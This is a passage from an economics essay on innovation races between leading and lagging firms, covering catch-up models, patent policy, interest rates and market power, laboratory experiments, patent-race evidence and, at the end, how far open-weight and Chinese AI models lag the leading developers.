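where *h* is now the rate at which copying closes one step. The left side counts moves from *n* to *n*+1 and the right side counts moves back. When the leader is faster, each gap has to be more common than the one before it, by a factor of 0.30/0.25 = 1.2 in the example. No set of shares that keeps growing can add up to 100%, so the firms never settle into a stable pattern.

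Real firms would also adjust their effort to the rule. Under one-step catch-up, a distant laggard has less reason to work hard, and a leader may relax once it is far enough ahead to be safe.

### Two versions of one economy

Acemoglu and Akcigit (2012), in *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation*, solve a model under both catch-up rules and let firms adjust their efforts. As in the model of Aghion and colleagues, each industry has two firms. Their products are identical, and each step raises productivity by 5%. Patents can expire at random. When one does, the laggard copies the leader's technology and draws level, however far behind it was, even in the version with one-step catch-up.

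| | One-jump catch-up, permanent patents | One-step catch-up, 50-year patents on average |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of a laggard one step behind | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Effort of a level firm | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Effort of a leader one step ahead | 0.29 | 1.10 |
| Share of industries that are level | 24% | 2% |
| Average time until the firms are level again | 4.5 years | About 25 years |
| Profits as a share of output | 5% | 44% |

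The fifth row follows from the efforts and the level shares. Under both rules, a leader that is one step ahead works harder than the laggard, a pattern called increasing dominance, but this usually leads to a long lead only under one-step catch-up. When the gap is near zero, effort is about three times as high under one-step catch-up as under the other rule, because the winner of an early contest can expect to stay ahead for decades.

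The comparison understates how much the catch-up rule affects how often firms are level, because Acemoglu and Akcigit gave the second economy shorter patents. With permanent ones, it would have had hardly any level industries. The profit share of 44% is far too high for a real economy, since they put American pre-tax profits at 7% of output in 2001. But this mismatch doesn't rule out one-step catch-up, because they chose the productivity of research to give realistic growth under one-jump catch-up and kept the same value for the one-step version.

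### Why protect the longest leads?

Acemoglu and Akcigit found that the best policy gives stronger patent protection to firms with longer leads, because that protection also motivates firms whose leads are still short. They call this effect the trickle-down of incentives. Aghion and colleagues had suggested giving firms with longer leads weaker protection, since they face the least competition.

Suppose a leader earns 6 a year when one step ahead and 10 when two steps ahead, and discounts future earnings at 5%. If its patent expires, it earns nothing more. If neither firm does further research, the two positions are worth the following amounts.

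| Patent policy | Value one step ahead | Value two steps ahead | Gain from the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents never expire | 120 | 200 | 80 |
| All patents expire at a rate of 0.15 a year | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Only the patents of one-step leaders expire, at 0.15 a year | 30 | 200 | 170 |

Weakening protection for all leaders cuts the gain from a second step ahead to a quarter of its original size. If only short leads are less protected, the gain more than doubles, because the second step then brings stronger protection as well as profit.

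In the full model with one-jump catch-up, the best policy lets patents expire after an average of 17 months for a one-step leader and 12.5 years for a two-step leader. Patents never expire for leaders three or more steps ahead. Compared with permanent patents, this policy raises a one-step leader's effort from 0.29 to 0.41 and growth from 1.86% to 2.04% a year. The share of level industries also rises from 24% to 46%, because most leads are small and small leads now end quickly. Level firms and laggards put in less effort than they do under permanent patents.

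When laggards must catch up one step at a time, shortening every patent to about nine years raises the share of industries in which rivals are level from 2% to 16%, but slows growth from 2.5% to 2.3%. Consumers still benefit on balance, because closer competition lowers prices. If patent protection instead increases with the size of the lead, rivals are level in 30% of industries and growth returns to 2.5%. Each policy is the best of its kind for consumers' long-run welfare, ignoring the years of adjustment.

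The trickle-down effect appears under both catch-up rules. It depends on firms being patient, because the reward for today's research may be several successes away. The cruder policy of weakening all patents equally is worthwhile in the one-step version, where laggards rarely catch up, but never in the one-jump version, where they already catch up often.

Acemoglu and Akcigit consider whether firms would voluntarily agree to a licence that brings a successful laggard level with the leader instead of one step closer. Because of the joint-profit effect, the leader would lose more than the laggard would gain, so no fee could satisfy both. A government can require licensing, and the best compulsory fee also rises with the size of the lead.

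In another version of the model, laggards can leapfrog the leader but may have to pay it for infringing its patent. When the infringement fee rises with the size of the lead, growth reaches 3.1% a year, partly because laggards that leapfrog improve the best technology too.

### How patience can discourage a laggard

Lower interest rates make future profits more valuable, so they should encourage every firm to do research. In *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth*, Liu, Mian and Sufi (2022) show that when a laggard must catch up one step at a time, lower rates encourage the leader more than the laggard, and that very low rates can slow progress.

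The analysis begins with a race in which a two-step lead is permanent. A leader earns 1 a year whether it is one or two steps ahead, level firms earn 0.5 each, and a laggard earns nothing. The second step adds no profit, so its only value is that it makes the lead permanent. The table gives the solution when a hazard rate of *x* costs 50*x*² a year.

| | Interest rate of 5% | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
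| Value of a permanent lead | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Value of being level | 7 | 13 | 25 |
| Effort of a level firm | 0.074 | 0.187 | 0.379 |
| Effort of a leader one step ahead | 0.054 | 0.180 | 0.375 |
| Effort of a laggard one step behind | 0.056 | 0.106 | 0.196 |
| Laggard's chance of drawing level before the lead becomes permanent | 51% | 37% | 34% |

At 5%, the laggard works slightly harder than the leader. At 1%, both work harder than they do at 5%, but the leader works almost twice as hard as the laggard.

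As in Harris and Vickers's races with a finish line, the laggard holds back because catching up would only lead to a costly contest. Two level firms together earn as much as a leader. At an interest rate of 1%, those earnings would be worth 100, but the two firms' positions are worth only about 50 in total because the expected cost of the contest uses up the rest. The effect is stronger when firms are more patient, because the prize is then larger.

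In the full model no lead is automatically permanent. The gap can grow without limit, and copying closes it one step at a time. To solve the model exactly, Liu and colleagues assume that the cost of effort rises in proportion to the hazard rate, up to a maximum. Each firm then generally works at full speed or not at all, which divides the race into three ranges:

- At small gaps, both firms do research.
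- At larger gaps, the laggard has given up, but the leader continues in order to build a buffer against copying.
- At the largest gaps, the leader stops too, because one more step of safety isn't worth its cost.

When interest rates fall, both firms keep doing research at gaps where they would previously have stopped, but the leader's range of gaps expands faster. A very patient leader treats even a distant threat as urgent, and an equally patient laggard expects a longer and longer fight to take the lead. As the interest rate minus the growth rate approaches zero, industries spend almost all their time at gaps where the laggard does no research, and the average gap grows without limit.

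Progress slows even though firms would work harder than before at many gap sizes. In a steady state, leaders can't advance faster than laggards on average, and laggards that do no research advance only by copying. If copying closes one step of the gap at rate *h* and each step multiplies productivity by λ, growth approaches *h* ln λ. In the version that Liu and colleagues fitted to American data, that limit is 0.0393 × ln 1.21, or about 0.75% a year.

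A 10% tax on leaders' profits or a 10% subsidy for laggards' research leaves this limit unchanged, whereas easier copying raises it. But if copying becomes easier only for laggards that are fairly close behind, its effect on growth disappears as interest rates approach the limit.

Laggards therefore become discouraged only if firms are patient and laggards must catch up one step at a time. Spillovers determine the minimum rate of growth. Liu and colleagues accept that lower interest rates would always speed up progress if laggards could always close the whole gap at once.

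### From the theory to American data

Interest rates fell for decades in rich countries, while concentration rose and productivity growth slowed. To see whether their mechanism could be large enough to matter, Liu and colleagues compared two steady states, one representing the United States in 1984–2000, with a real interest rate of 4.69%, and the other 2001–2016, with a rate of 1.09%. In their model, as in the data, productivity growth falls from 1.10% to 0.76% a year and profits rise from 14% to 17% of revenue. They chose four parameters to match these four growth and profit figures, so the close fit shows that the mechanism could explain the changes but doesn't independently test whether it did.

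The timing of the slowdown is a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues reported that a fall in interest rates from 4% to 2% would speed up growth for less than one quarter before slowing it. Chikis, Goldberg and López-Salido (2023), in *A Comment on "Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth"*, found an error in the time scale and a missing part of the growth calculation. With both corrected, the fall in rates causes a productivity boom that lasts about 20 years, and the gap between leaders and laggards grows much more slowly.

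The correction does not change the long-run theory. But if the economy takes decades to adjust, two adjoining periods of about 16 years are a poor approximation of two steady states, and the slowdown the model predicts might come long after the one it was meant to explain.

### A small chance of catching up at once

The same three economists had already raised a more basic objection in *Do Low Interest Rates Harm Innovation, Competition, and Productivity Growth?* (López-Salido, Goldberg and Chikis, 2021). In their model, a laggard's success usually closes one step of the gap but sometimes closes all of it. When they gave each success in Liu and colleagues' model a 5% chance of closing the whole gap, the slowdown at low interest rates almost disappeared.

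The fixed-effort example helps explain why such a small chance matters. With hazard rates of 0.30 for the leader and 0.25 for the laggard, the expected change in a gap of *n* steps is

0.30 − 0.25 × [1 + φ(*n* − 1)],

where φ is the chance that a success closes the whole gap. If φ is 5%, the gap tends to grow below five steps and shrink above five. It no longer grows without limit, and the leader is 8.3 steps ahead on average when the firms aren't level. A rare jump has a large effect because it erases more steps the further behind the laggard is. It also gives a patient laggard a reason to continue at any distance, since it might not have to win a long series of contests.

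López-Salido and colleagues estimated this chance, φ, for real firms by looking for parameters that reproduce American data on productivity growth, markups (prices relative to costs), research spending, the value of patents and the volatility of profits. They estimated φ at 28%. In the fixed-effort example, the firms would then be level 17% of the time, and the leader would be an average of 3.4 steps ahead the rest of the time.

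In their estimated model, reducing the rate at which households discount the future from 2% to 0.25% raises growth from 1.03% to 1.19% a year and shrinks the average gap between leaders and laggards. The discouragement that Liu and colleagues describe is still present. When the discount rate falls by one percentage point, the higher value of future profits adds 0.15 percentage points to growth, firms' reactions to one another subtract 0.06, and a slight shift towards closer competition adds 0.01.

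The best evidence for a high φ is the scarcity of very high markups. In the data, about 12% of industries have an average markup above 40%, and the estimated model gives 11%. Lowering φ to 5% in the model, with nothing else changed, raises that share to 83%. This evidence is indirect, because nobody observed laggards closing gaps of known size. Other changes to the model might lower markups without any jumps.

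The estimate also assumes that a laggard thirty steps behind is as likely to close the whole gap as one three steps behind. Liu and colleagues expect their result to hold if the chance of such a jump approaches zero as the gap grows. Whether patience favours leaders therefore depends on what happens to distant laggards, which are the hardest to study.

### A test with stock prices

If low interest rates strengthen leaders, a further fall in rates should raise their stock market value more than their rivals'. *Falling Rates and Rising Superstars* (Kroen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a companion to Liu and colleagues' paper, tests this using 247 scheduled announcements by the US central bank between 1994 and 2024. It measures stock price changes in the half hour around each announcement, when unexpected news about interest rates moves prices and little else has time to affect them.

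Kroen and colleagues define leaders as the top 5% of listed firms in each industry by market value. From 2007 on, when interest rates were low, these firms gained proportionally more than others from a fall in rates. For each 0.1-percentage-point fall in the one-year rate, a typical leader gained about $360 million more than it would have in the earlier period of high rates. An earlier version of the research used stock returns from 1980 on, and Chicago Booth reported a similar advantage for leaders.

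Leaders also expanded more in the following quarters. With rates near zero, a fall of 0.1 percentage points led to a 7% larger increase in leaders' property, plant and equipment than in other firms'. The advantage shrank at higher rates, and Kroen and colleagues estimate that it would vanish between 3% and 5%.

The short window makes it fairly clear that interest-rate news caused the changes in stock prices, but it is less clear that discouraged laggards had anything to do with it. A standard formula values a firm at its earnings divided by the difference between the interest rate and the firm's expected growth rate. If the interest rate falls from 5% to 4.9%, a firm with expected growth of 1% gains 2.6% in value, while one with 3% gains 5.3%. A leader with better growth prospects would therefore gain more even if it had no rivals.

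Another possible explanation is that rate cuts reduce borrowing costs more for leaders than for other firms. When rates were near zero, a cut of 0.1 percentage points lowered leaders' borrowing costs by 0.27 percentage points relative to those of other firms. Liu and colleagues' model excludes this advantage because it assumes that both firms face the same interest rate. Kroen and colleagues do not try to identify the mechanism or estimate how much the long decline in interest rates contributed to market power. Their results support the claim that low interest rates favour large firms, but provide little evidence about the catch-up rule.

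### When knowledge spreads more slowly

Akcigit and Ates explain the American trends differently. In *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism and Lessons From Endogenous Growth Theory* (2021), they argue that knowledge now spreads more slowly from leading firms to laggards, which could account for rising concentration and a widening gap between firms. One possible cause is that leaders have become better at preventing others from using what they know.

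According to López-Salido and colleagues, laggards in the Akcigit and Ates model mostly catch up one step at a time. About 4% of laggards' innovations close the whole gap, and copying closes it at a rate of about 0.011 a year. New firms can also enter.

When most research closes the gap one step at a time, even rare copying contributes much to keeping firms close together. To illustrate, we can split the laggard's rate of 0.25 in the fixed-effort example into 0.20 for research, which closes one step, and 0.05 for copying, which closes the whole gap.

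| Rate of copying per year | Share of time level | Average gap when one firm leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14% | 4 steps |
| 0.01 | 4% | 13 steps |

The average lead triples even though both firms do the same amount of research as before. If research, like copying, closed the whole gap in one jump, the same fall in copying would raise the average lead only from 2.2 to 2.4 steps. Slower diffusion therefore explains wider leads much better if research closes gaps gradually. How quickly AI developers learn from one another could matter for the same reason.

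The effect on growth is harder to predict, since less imitation can raise or lower growth in the model of Aghion and colleagues. Slower diffusion explains both higher concentration and slower growth only if the loss of close competition outweighs the stronger incentive to get ahead.

According to López-Salido and colleagues, growth in the Akcigit and Ates model rises steadily as the discount rate falls, which is the usual effect of patience. If so, low interest rates would have partly offset the slowdown rather than caused it. Liu and colleagues think the two explanations could reinforce each other, because low rates give leaders a stronger incentive to exploit any barrier to copying.

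Low interest rates lengthen leads when laggards must catch up one step at a time. Slower copying also lengthens them, so rising concentration alone can't show which is the cause. A lasting rise in interest rates would be more informative, because leads should eventually shrink if low rates had lengthened them but stay long if slower copying had.

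## Do leaders pull ahead in laboratory experiments and real industries?

Laboratory experiments, unlike national statistics, let economists set the rules of a race, randomly choose who starts ahead, and record what everyone spends. But the subjects are often students playing for small sums, so it also matters whether real industries show the same patterns.

### Do people who are ahead invest more?

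*Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's prediction that the leader invests more than the laggard. Leaders did not invest more than rivals fairly close behind. In theory, a distant laggard should almost give up, but the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied rivals invested more near the finish, as predicted. But subjects generally invested more the further they had progressed, a pattern Zizzo could not explain.

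The experiment had 36 subjects, according to Thompson and Kuhn's *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (2017). A sample that small could easily miss a modest difference in effort between close rivals. The result at wide gaps is harder to dismiss, because the theory predicts a large difference there. In the version that Karagözoğlu and colleagues solved, a firm with a three-step lead exerts four times as much effort as its rival.

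*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which progress did not depend on luck and leaders did invest more. Its 94 subjects played 470 races in pairs. In each round, a subject could buy nothing, one point for 0.2 or two points for 0.8. The first to reach 16 points won a prize of 20, and subjects who tied split it. If both subjects invested in the same round, each also gained a bonus point. The bonus represents absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to learn from a rival's research while doing its own.

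In theory, rivals who are level both invest heavily. A laggard who is two or more points behind quits at once, and the leader then invests less for the rest of the race. Subjects were much less willing to quit than the theory predicts. The averages in the table are calculated from how often subjects chose each level of investment.

| Gap at the start of the round | Leader's average investment (theory: 1) | Laggard's average investment (theory: 0) | Laggards who invested nothing |
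|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.70 | 1.40 | 21% |
| 3 points | 1.41 | 1.15 | 33% |
| 4 points | 1.47 | 0.78 | 53% |

These figures contradict the prediction that a two-point lead ends the race, but they support increasing dominance, since the leader invested more than the laggard at every gap. Both subjects get the bonus point or neither does, so the gap changes only by the difference in their investments. On average, it grew by about 0.3 points a round when the lead was two or three points, and by 0.7 when it was four. Laggards who were five or more points behind invested nothing about 94% of the time.

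Across all the races, subjects invested most when they were level, less when they were ahead and least when they were behind. In the longer races, they invested an average of 1.65 when level, 1.47 when ahead and 0.84 when behind. Kassab and Xie tested these differences by comparing each subject's investment in one position with the same subject's investment in another, so the pattern doesn't arise merely because keen investors tend to end up in front.

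After a round in which both subjects had received the bonus point, level subjects also invested about 0.3 points more, and laggards about 1.0 more. Kassab and Xie conclude that learning from a rival encourages further research. But subjects received the bonus only if both had just invested, so the laggards who received it hadn't given up and would probably have kept investing anyway. Races without a bonus would separate the two explanations, but every race in the experiment had one.

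### Do early leads last?

Subjects who started ahead in Kassab and Xie's experiment won about 95% of the time. That win rate is weak evidence about effort, because the race involved no luck. If both subjects had always invested the same amount, the one who started ahead would have won every race.

Races that started level are more informative. In the half of the sessions that began with long races and then moved to short ones, 57% of the subjects who started level won or shared the prize in the long races, compared with 91% in the short ones. The figure would be 50% if every race had a single winner and 100% if every pair tied. So when subjects started level, one pulled ahead in most of the long races, while most of the short races ended in a tie, although the theory predicts a tie in both. Inexperience may be part of the reason, since the difference disappeared in sessions that began with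 the short races.

Leads also tended to last in an experiment on races with no fixed end. *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) studied races with several prizes and uncertain progress. In theory, small changes in the rules determine whether firms keep competing or one becomes an entrenched leader. The subjects' behaviour varied much less than the theory predicts, and most versions of the race tended towards entrenched leadership.

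Subjects in this experiment invested most when they were close to their rivals, whereas in Hörner's model of an endless race, competition need not be fiercest then. Breitmoser and colleagues could explain the subjects' behaviour with a variant of Markov perfect equilibrium in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. They did not need to assume that subjects enjoyed beating a rival.

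Zizzo's earlier race had a finish line but produced no entrenched leader, while the endless race did not stay close. If a finish line made leads grow, the results should have been the reverse. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show what caused this, but they do not support the idea that removing the finish line is enough to keep rivals level.

### How competition affects the laggard

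*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) tested a different part of the theory, how fiercer competition affects level firms and laggards. In the main experiment, 86 subjects played a step-by-step race in pairs. On their turn, a subject could buy a chance *p* of advancing one step for 600*p*² points, so a 50% chance cost 150 points. Laggards received another 30 percentage points free, to represent copying.

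The leader earned 200 points a round and the laggard nothing. Subjects who were level earned 100 points each under "no competition", as if they were colluding perfectly, and nothing under "full competition". After each round, the game had either a 10% chance of ending, which made subjects behave more like patient firms, or an 80% chance, which made them behave more like impatient ones.

The table shows approximately what chance of success subjects bought, leaving out the laggard's free 30 percentage points.

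| | No competition | Full competition |
|---|---|---|
| Level, long games | 28% | 38% |
| Level, short games | 21% | 27% |
| Laggard, long games | 30% | 24% |
| Laggard, short games | 26% | 15% |

Competition made level subjects invest more and laggards invest less, as the step-by-step models predict. It reduced laggards' investment more in the short games, where they had less time to profit from catching up. It raised level subjects' investment more in the long games, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

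The theory predicted the direction of changes in investment better than the amounts invested. In a short game with full competition, a laggard who drew level earned nothing at first, and the game would probably end before the laggard could take the lead. A laggard who cared only about money would have invested almost nothing, yet subjects paid for a 15% chance of success. Laggards also persisted too long in Kassab and Xie's races. A firm that stands to lose millions may quit more readily than a student risking a few francs, so laboratory experiments could overstate how long laggards keep going.

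The table includes only the first round of each game because that was the only round in which chance decided who was behind. In later rounds, a player might be behind because they were cautious and had invested little from the start. Data on real firms nearly always have this problem, since firms rarely get ahead or fall behind at random.

In a second experiment, 118 subjects played in pairs for 50 rounds. They took turns investing, and each success moved a subject one step forward, so a leader could build up a long lead. The share of time that pairs were level was about ten percentage points lower with full competition than with none. This supports the prediction that fierce competition leaves one firm ahead more often.

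The gap was no more than one step in about 80% of observations, but the experiment's rules did much to keep the gap small. A leader had to pay 54 points for the 30% chance that a laggard received free. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues did not compare leaders' investments with laggards', so although their results could have contradicted the predicted effects of competition, those results can't settle whether leaders invest more than laggards.

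### The inverted U

Fiercer competition encourages level firms to innovate but discourages laggards. It may therefore speed up innovation while firms are often level, then slow it down once most industries have a leader. A graph of innovation against competition would then be an inverted U.

The one-step example from the discussion of step-by-step models produces a slight inverted U with an imitation rate of 0.15 a year. The frontier advances 0.160 times a year when a level firm earns half of a leader's profit, 0.167 times when it earns a fifth, and 0.164 times when it earns nothing.

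The evidence from real industries is mixed. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2011) traces the inverted U to a 1967 paper by Scherer. Several later papers also found it, including Aghion et al. (2005). Others found that innovation only rises, or only falls, as market concentration increases.

Such comparisons are hard to interpret because innovation also affects competition. A firm that invents something valuable may gain market share and raise its prices, so an industry can look uncompetitive because it has been innovative. The 2005 paper tried to address this with instrumental variables, which are outside influences that change competition and affect innovation only through that change.

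Critics still doubt that comparisons across industries reveal much. According to Igami, Gilbert blamed the conflicting results partly on differences between industries and on studies that didn't account for the conditions theorists had identified. Cohen went further in a 2010 survey, arguing that factors such as demand and technological opportunity determine both competition and innovation.

In the 50-round experiment, technology advanced further as competition increased, rather than following an inverted U. The leading subject in each pair reached an average technology level of 11.7 with no competition, 12.2 with intermediate competition and 13.5 with full competition. This is consistent with the step-by-step models, in which fiercer competition is more likely to speed up progress when imitation is easy. Laggards in the experiment could catch up easily with their free 30% chance.

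The inverted U concerns total innovation rather than who innovates, so even strong evidence for it would not help much in judging whether leaders pull away. The experimental finding that competition makes level pairs rarer is more relevant.

### Races that leave no record

If a firm quits soon after falling behind, outsiders may never learn that it was competing. Researchers therefore mostly observe races in which the laggard kept going.

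This can reverse the apparent pattern of effort. Suppose half of all laggards quit immediately and the other half work 20% harder than the leader. The average laggard then exerts only 60% of the leader's effort. But a researcher who sees only the races that continue will find laggards working 20% harder than the leader, and will mistake increasing dominance for action-reaction.

Thompson and Kuhn found a way to observe patent races in which two firms finished close together. The American patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so a firm may apply for a patent without knowing that a rival has already claimed the same invention. An examiner then rejects the overlapping claims in the later application. In April 2005, for example, Cardiac Pacemakers applied for a patent covering a way to identify cardiac events. Pacesetter filed an overlapping application eight months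 later and received a patent, but without some of the claims it wanted.

Thompson and Kuhn searched more than four million patent office documents for such rejections. They counted two applications as a race if the firms had filed them within 18 months of each other. By this measure, 10–11% of patents were in a race. In 2005 the share was 15.7% for computers and 4.9% for biotechnology.

These figures show that near-simultaneous invention is common, but they can't show how often a small lead makes a rival quit. Thompson and Kuhn point out that their method would find no races if every laggard dropped out early. They take the many races they found as support for models in which laggards keep competing.

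That conclusion is reasonable for the races in their data, but some of the firms may not have known that they had a rival. In epsilon-preemption, a follower quits because it learns that it is behind. Two firms that work in secret and file for patents a few months apart don't contradict this, because neither knew of the other's progress. Their behaviour fits the models in which firms learn of a rival's progress late.

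### What winning a close race changes

To measure the effect of winning, Thompson and Kuhn studied patent applications filed within six months of each other. In races this close, a minor event such as a lawyer's illness could decide which firm filed first. The winners and losers also looked very similar beforehand, and the 100 firms with the most patents in the data won about as often as chance would predict.

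About two-thirds of the losers in the wider sample still received a patent, though a narrower one. A laggard therefore has more reason to finish the race than in most patent-race models, where the winner takes all.

Thompson and Kuhn found that winners of patent races were 11% more likely than losers to do follow-on research, and did 14% more of it. They measured follow-on research by counting how often a firm's later patents cited the patent it had been racing for. The winners' later patents were also closer in content to the original invention than the losers' were, which suggests that losers were working around the winner's patent.

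The follow-on research is consistent with increasing dominance within a single line of research, but the effect is modest and reflects the value of a legal right more than that of a technical lead. The two firms had reached nearly the same point at nearly the same time, but one could exclude the other from part of the technology. A firm with a technical lead but no patent might respond differently.

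Winning a race had no detectable effect on a firm's total research spending or profits. Large firms take part in many races and win about half of the close ones, so their gains and losses mostly cancel out. A firm can therefore fall behind on one project without falling behind overall. Models with one project per firm leave out this possibility.

### Leaders and newcomers in the disk drive industry

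Disk drives are useful for studying technological rivalry because many firms competed over several generations of the product. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms behind the leader innovated more than the leader did. The result held after accounting for technological opportunity, financing constraints and firms entering or leaving the industry.

Lerner saw this as support for Reinganum's theory, in which an established firm gains less from innovating because a new product would replace some of the profits it already earns. But there are other possible explanations. A trailing firm can improve on its last product by copying known techniques, while the leader has to find something new. The leader may also have reached first place partly by luck, which is unlikely to recur every year.

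The pattern was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where there were many entrants. In both situations, a firm has less reason to react to a particular rival. This favours rivalry as an explanation, because luck or easy copying alone should have produced about as strong a pattern in these cases.

Lerner's result counts against the claim that leaders generally innovate more. It is weaker evidence about how much effort leaders and laggards make, because a laggard with an easier next step can innovate more often while spending less. It also doesn't show that laggards usually overtook the leader, because that depends on how much each innovation improved their technology.

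In the same industry, a leader's position seems to have depended on the age of the technology. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, which covers 1977 to 1997, presents evidence that leadership persisted in mature generations of drives. Small firms tended to market their innovations themselves when they pioneered a new generation or improved a young one, but to license them in mature generations. A leader could therefore hold its position throughout one generation and lose it when the next arrived.

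Igami studied one such change, from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers, using data for 1981–1998. Established firms were slower than newcomers to introduce the smaller drive. To find out why, Igami built a model in which each firm decides every year whether to enter the market, leave it, keep selling the old drive or introduce the new one.

Igami first used sales data to estimate how readily customers substituted one drive for the other, and therefore how much of its old business a firm would lose by selling the new drive. Igami then worked out production costs and profits for different numbers of competitors, and finally looked for the costs of innovation that best explained when firms had entered, left or innovated. To see how much each incentive had mattered, Igami simulated firms that ignored one incentive at a time.

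The results suggest that established firms had a substantial cost advantage and a strong incentive to innovate before their rivals. They delayed anyway, because the new drive would take sales from their old one. This replacement effect explained at least 51% of the difference in when established firms and newcomers innovated.

The incentive to keep rivals out was strong, as Gilbert and Newbery argued, but in this case the replacement effect that Reinganum stressed outweighed it. Igami's findings count against the view that an incumbent with lower costs will always innovate first.

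The exact share depends on the model being right, since nobody observed the costs of innovation directly. If managers were slow for reasons the model leaves out, such as bureaucracy, the estimates would attribute their delay to something else. The study also compares established firms with newcomers during a change of technology, not a leader with a laggard when both are improving the same product.

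### When higher spending is a sign of weakness

The competition between Intel and AMD, the two main makers of processors for personal computers, is closer to the two-firm races in the theory. Goettler and Gordon (2011) estimated a model of it in which a firm's chance of improving its product depends on how much it invests, how effective its research is, and the quality gap between the leader's product and the follower's.

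Samano and Santugini (2015), in *Long-Run Market Configurations in a Dynamic Quality-Ladder Model with Heterogeneity*, report that the estimated effectiveness was 0.0010 for Intel and 0.0019 for AMD. They use a simple formula to turn investment into a chance of success:

chance of success = α*x* / (1 + α*x*),

where *x* is investment and α is effectiveness. Two firms have the same chance when α*x* is the same for both. If we put the two estimates into this formula, Intel has to invest 1.9 times as much as AMD to have the same chance of improving its product. At equal spending, AMD would improve more often.

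Even if Intel spent 50% more than AMD, AMD would still be more likely to make the next advance. The gap between their products could further change their relative chances.

Samano and Santugini used simulations to study how such differences affect competition in the long run. Each success raises a firm's quality by one level, and occasionally both firms lose a level, for instance because customers come to expect more. In an example where one firm's research is much more effective, the other firm invests more at almost every combination of quality levels, out of need rather than because it is ahead, and its position is still worth less.

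The firm with the more effective research doesn't always dominate. Depending on how effective each firm's research is and how quickly quality erodes, both firms may survive, one may take over, or the market may collapse. With some combinations, either firm can become dominant. Both firms survive less often when quality erodes faster.

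## How well do these models' assumptions fit rival AI developers?

AI developers release new models every few months, and outside testers run them on the same tasks, so their relative positions are fairly easy to follow. Testers usually report a lag, which is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The lags below come from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index; AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute; and CAISI (2026), its American counterpart. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers.

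| Who is behind | When | Tester | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, overall | October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| Open-weight models, overall | January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Open-weight models, hacking tasks | 2025 | AISI | 6–10 months |
| Open-weight models, hacking tasks | July 2026 | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Open-weight models, hacking tasks | October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
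| China's DeepSeek V4 Pro, behind American models | April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |

The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of test. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI's estimate of eight months is better evidence, because CAISI picked its tests in advance and kept some unpublished. DeepSeek itself put the lag at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

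A short lag in time can also hide a large gap in performance if the leader has just jumped ahead. In June 2026 the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). But the best closed model at that time scored 60.

The lead among the top American developers changes often. On Epoch AI's index, Google was ahead in November 2025, OpenAI in December, Google again in February 2026 and OpenAI again in March. The margins in the last three changes were about one point or less, far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the two companies were close to neck and neck.

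### Is there a finish line?

Today's competition looks mostly like an endless race, since no release so far has ended it. Developers sell access to their models month by month, and a model earns money until a better or cheaper one displaces it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding and similar tasks have lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

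Some people still expect a finish line. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading and a following country racing towards AI that is better than human scientists in every field. In the main version, the race ends for both countries when one gets there. Gan calls this an assumption and also considers a version in which the second country continues.

The value of overtaking depends on whether developers gain profits or power during the race or only a prize at the end. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader pauses for three years while the follower secretly continues. The follower overtakes, but the leader restarts and still reaches the end first. The follower's temporary lead would be valuable only if it brought profits or power before the end.

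AI developers may be in Rasmusen's mixed case, which has benefits in every period and a large final payoff (a "balloon"). A laggard that expects to miss that payoff can still earn money from its products, so it has less reason to quit.

### What is a lead worth?

A laggard can earn a good profit if its product differs from the leader's, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues, and AI models do differ. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studied LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Relative to their overall ratings, Google's and Meta's models did well at creative writing, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's did well at following instructions.

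Customers also use models that are somewhat behind. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, models within 150 rating points of the Arena leader processed at least 70% of the text. On the usual rating scale, a model 150 points behind the leader wins about 30% of votes against it.

For routine work, though, price matters more. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios, in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), that cheaper models are good enough for many tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Any company can offer an open-weight model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. A leader can charge little extra for work that an open model does equally well, so it has to earn its profit from harder tasks. The market for routine work resembles the case of identical products, in which the joint-profit effect favours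 the leader.

Revenue seems to fall much faster than capability as a developer drops behind. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI (2026). Its models are only months behind, but even if its revenue doubled in 2026, as it has every year since 2022, Anthropic's annualised revenue would be about 300 times as large. The lag doesn't explain the whole difference, because companies can also run Z.ai's open models without paying it. Nobody has measured how a developer's profit changes with its lead when everything else stays the same.

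### One jump or many steps?

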